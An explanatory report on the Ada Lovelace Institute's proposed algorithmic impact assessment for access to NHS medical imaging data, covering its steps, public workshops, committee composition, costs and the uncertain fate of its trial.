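The images would come from the National Medical Imaging Platform, a proposed national collection of chest X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. It would extend the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database, which the NHS set up early in the pandemic. Digital Health News (2021) described these as the two major projects of the Lab's imaging programme. When the institute published its report in February 2022, the platform was still a proposal and nobody had put a real application through the assessment. The institute calls the work a case study of designing a process, and says that trials and evaluation still had to follow. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021), the agreement behind the project, promised steps for a trial in case the Lab set up the platform.

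The researchers reviewed the literature, studied documents from the Lab and its two imaging projects, and interviewed 20 people, including NHS staff, clinicians and developers who might apply for access to the images. This evidence can show what a small company thinks it could manage, but not whether the assessment would prevent harm.

Medical AI in Britain already faces several checks. The medicines regulator classifies devices by their risk to patients, data protection assessments deal with personal data, and research ethics committees examine a study's methods. The institute thought these checks neglected effects on society and involved the public too little. It cites an eye-scanning system in Thailand whose success depended on the lighting and internet connection at each site. When the system failed, staff had to refer patients to hospitals that some patients would struggle to reach.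 Researchers learned this by talking to clinicians, and a test of the software's accuracy would not have revealed it.

### A lung-scan tool in seven steps

A start-up training software to find lung nodules (abnormal growths that can be early cancer) on CT scans might apply to the platform for more scans. It would go through a team exercise, a first filter, a public workshop, a revision, a decision on access, publication and a later review.

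The team begins with a self-assessment. The project lead holds a meeting of two to three hours, and a notetaker spends another hour or two writing up the answers in a standard template. The team describes the tool and the people it affects, and considers whether it could widen health inequalities, increase surveillance or invite misuse. It then describes the best case, in which the start-up's software finds cancers earlier, and the worst, in which the software misses nodules in patients whose scans were rare in the training data and radiologists trust it anyway. For each harm, the team judges how important and urgent it is and how hard it would be to detect or put right, and suggests ways to reduce it. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the template does not produce a score, because the institute wanted teams to consider a wider range of effects.

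Next, an administrator checks that the template is complete, and committee members without a conflict of interest decide whether the application can proceed. They can reject it if the answers are full of jargon or identify an unacceptable risk to patients or clinicians. Because of the second ground, they might reject the start-up if it wrote frankly about missed cancers, but let a rival that described the same risk vaguely go through to the workshop.

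For the workshops, the Lab recruits a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, chosen to include groups that such exercises usually miss. Eight to 12 of them attend each three-hour workshop, which covers a single application. The developers have 20 minutes to explain the tool in plain English and another 20 to take questions. The panellists then spend up to an hour discussing who could benefit and who could be harmed, and the developers speak only if the facilitator asks them about a point of fact. Somebody who lives far from a hospital, for example, might ask what happens to patients who can't easily return for a second scan. Finally, the panellists sort the harms into themes and vote on which matter most.

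Two independent experts, one in data ethics or computer science and one in biomedical science, help the panel, though the detailed workshop plan describes the first as ideal and the second as optional. An NHS rapporteur writes an account of the discussion, and the panellists check it.

The start-up now revises its assessment. It might promise to test the software separately on under-represented groups, or to arrange follow-up scans closer to patients' homes. The panellists have two to four weeks to comment on these plans by email, and can say whether they think the tool should go ahead.

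The committee reads the revised assessment alongside the rapporteur's account. If the two differ significantly, the committee can send the start-up back to do more work or refuse access. Under the institute's guidelines, members should also consider whether a patient affected by the tool would find the start-up's plans reasonable. Two people from the start-up attend to present its case, and the committee decides by majority vote.

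The Lab then publishes the assessment on a central website, with a contact at the start-up for questions. The institute's documents differ on which assessments are published. According to the main report, the Lab publishes every assessment that has been through the workshop. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), the guide for applicants, limits publication to successful ones unless the applicant chooses otherwise. The committee has to announce its decisions within a month either way, so under the guide's rule people might learn that the committee had refused the start-up without being able to read the assessment.

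The start-up reviews its assessment after two years, or sooner if the tool or its use changes significantly. The committee can make the review a condition of continued access to the scans. But by then the start-up may have finished training its software and sold it to hospitals, so losing access would matter much less. The institute relies mainly on the medicines regulator to deal with harm that appears once the tool is in use, since the regulator already collects reports of incidents involving medical devices.

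### Learning and accountability

Under the institute's proposal, the developers write the assessment, the panel questions it and the committee decides. The institute divides the work this way for two reasons. It wants developers to think about the effects of their product while they can still change it, and they will learn most from doing the assessment themselves. One interviewee complained that existing governance processes involved "lots of the forms written in language I don't understand" and was relieved when specialist colleagues took over. A developer who hands over the form in this way learns little from it. The institute also wants accountability, which requires somebody independent to judge the result.

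These aims can conflict because the same document has to serve both. Several interviewees warned that teams would write with public relations in mind if they knew the Lab would publish their answers. Others worried about commercial secrets. The institute responded by leaving detailed technical information out of the template, which should help protect those secrets but does little to encourage frankness. The workshop is a better safeguard, since panellists can raise harms that the developers preferred not to mention, and the rapporteur's account goes to the committee separately.

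An earlier draft had applicants organise these workshops themselves, but the institute changed the plan because of its interviews. Health researchers in Britain often involve patients in their work, but small companies and laboratories said they lacked the money and struggled to find participants. One interviewee wondered why patients would want to talk to a small company. The institute was also concerned about "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people and then plays down their objections. An applicant that ran its own workshop would have a reason to do this.

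The institute would prefer a central body independent of both the applicants and the NHS to run the workshops, but it gives the job to the NHS AI Lab. This spares small applicants the cost and removes the most direct conflict of interest. However, the Lab has interests of its own, because it exists to speed up the adoption of AI in the health service and would want developers to use its platform. It also recruits the panel, supplies the rapporteur and fills two seats on the committee. The workshop plan allows the facilitator to be a researcher from the applicant's own organisation, provided that person stays impartial, which brings back some of the risk of a direct conflict of interest.

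### Who sits on the committee

Data & Society had argued that an assessment needs a source of legitimacy such as a law. Britain had no law requiring algorithmic impact assessments, and the Ada Lovelace Institute did not want to wait for one, so it relied on the NHS's control of the images. The NHS already used committees to decide who could have its data, including one for the Covid database. The institute proposed that such a committee also consider a product's effects on society.

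The committee would have at least 11 members. An independent chair and deputy chair would lead it, and the deputy would come from a patients' rights or civil society group. The other members would include five academics (two social scientists and one each from biomedicine, computer science, and law and data ethics), two patient representatives and two members of the Lab.

The institute admits that this may leave the patients outweighed. With all 11 members voting, the two patient representatives would need four allies to win. The draft rules also allow the committee to meet without them, because a quorum requires half of the independent members, including a biomedical scientist and a social scientist, and either the chair or the deputy, but no patient representative. The rules could easily have required a patient to be present for every decision. The institute suggests that one or two workshop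 panellists should ideally join the committee as full members.

The workshop panel advises but has no vote on access, and the institute concedes that nothing guarantees its discussion will change a product. Ideally, the institute says, patients would share in design decisions and meet again, before hospitals started using the tool, to say whether it should go ahead. It considered these further rounds beyond the scope of the project.

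The committee also sits inside the NHS and has no basis in statute. The institute recognises that the committee could face political pressure to favour certain decisions, and that its future would depend on NHS funding. Its members might find the work unfamiliar, since data access committees have mostly dealt with privacy. The committee controls only access to the NHS's images, so it cannot stop a company that gets scans elsewhere, and it has no say over a project until the developers ask for data.

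Few organisations outside health control anything that developers need as much, so the institute does not expect the arrangement to transfer easily. In 2022 algorithmic impact assessment also lacked the established consultants and regulators that environmental assessment has. The institute therefore accepts that some companies may have to run and judge their own assessments, including the public workshops. It accepts this only as a stopgap, because self-assessment removes most of the independence and outside scrutiny that make an assessment useful for accountability. But the institute does not say what would end the stopgap, and a company used to judging itself has little reason to ask for an outside assessor.

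### Forty applications a year

The Lab worried that it could not run a workshop for every applicant. If the platform received 40 applications a year and each workshop drew eight to 12 people from a panel of 25 to 30, each panellist would attend about 11 to 19 workshops a year. That is 32 to 58 hours of discussion, plus time spent reading developers' plans. People with demanding jobs, young children or poor health would probably be the first to drop out, and the panel needs their experience.

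The Lab could recruit a new panel every quarter, which the workshop plan allows. Each panellist would then attend roughly three to five workshops, but the Lab would have to find and train 100 to 120 people a year.

Panellists' time looks like a bigger obstacle than their pay. The institute estimated that recruiting, administering and paying a panel for five workshops would cost about £19,000 to £28,000, excluding staff and venues. At that rate, 40 applications would cost roughly £150,000 to £220,000. The estimate is probably too high, because it includes pay for all 30 panellists at all five workshops, even though no more than 12 would attend each one.

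The Lab suggested selecting only some applications for a workshop. The institute objected that staff would have to guess which projects were risky before patients had discussed them, and would tend to choose those with risks that existing checks already covered. It wanted every applicant that passed the filter to have a workshop at first. Once the committee had made enough decisions, it could use them to select applications for workshops, or similar projects could share one. The objection is reasonable, but holding a workshop for every applicant would give the Lab the most work at the beginning, when its staff had the least experience.

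### The trial and the Lab's budget

In 2022 the NHS announced that the Lab would pilot the process as part of the procedure for granting access to the Covid database and the proposed platform, according to Computer Weekly's *NHS England works with Ada Lovelace Institute to tackle AI bias*. The pilot was still to come, and the institute's report contains no results from it.

NHS England's undated web page *Governing the use of data for AI* describes the assessment as "being trialled" for imaging collections such as the Covid database. A few searches found no completed assessment and no evaluation of the trial, and so no public evidence of how long the exercise took in practice, whether panellists changed a product or whether the committee refused anyone. The Lab may still have run the trial, since applicants could have completed assessments that nobody published.

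It is also unclear what happened to the platform. NHS England's *AI Imaging* page, also undated, describes the Lab as still "looking to extend" the Covid database into the national platform.

The institute had good reason to worry about money. Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* reported that the health department had cut the Lab's total budget from a promised £250 million to £139 million, a figure NHS England gave in May 2024. This money had also paid for the Covid database and the Lab's AI ethics programme. An independent evaluation of the Lab in April 2025 called for national support to sustain AI projects, according to Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025).

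Cresswell and Williams's *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* (2026) compared the Lab with two earlier NHS technology programmes, using 85 interviews about the Lab and almost 1,000 about the others. It found that ministers and managers kept changing, that programmes started and ended too quickly, and that the NHS repeatedly lost what it had learned. These findings suggest that a committee meant to build up a body of past decisions over several years would have been vulnerable in the NHS without a legal duty to keep it going, though they don't show that budget cuts stopped the trial.

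### From a committee to outside auditors

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute already thought that an independent third party should ideally examine impact assessments, and that assessments worked best alongside other checks such as audits. Lara Groves, the report's lead author, was also the first author of *Auditing Work*, the 2024 study of New York's hiring law.

The NHS committee would have been in a stronger position than the New York auditors in that study, because it could demand information before releasing any images. The auditors had no comparable leverage over the vendors.
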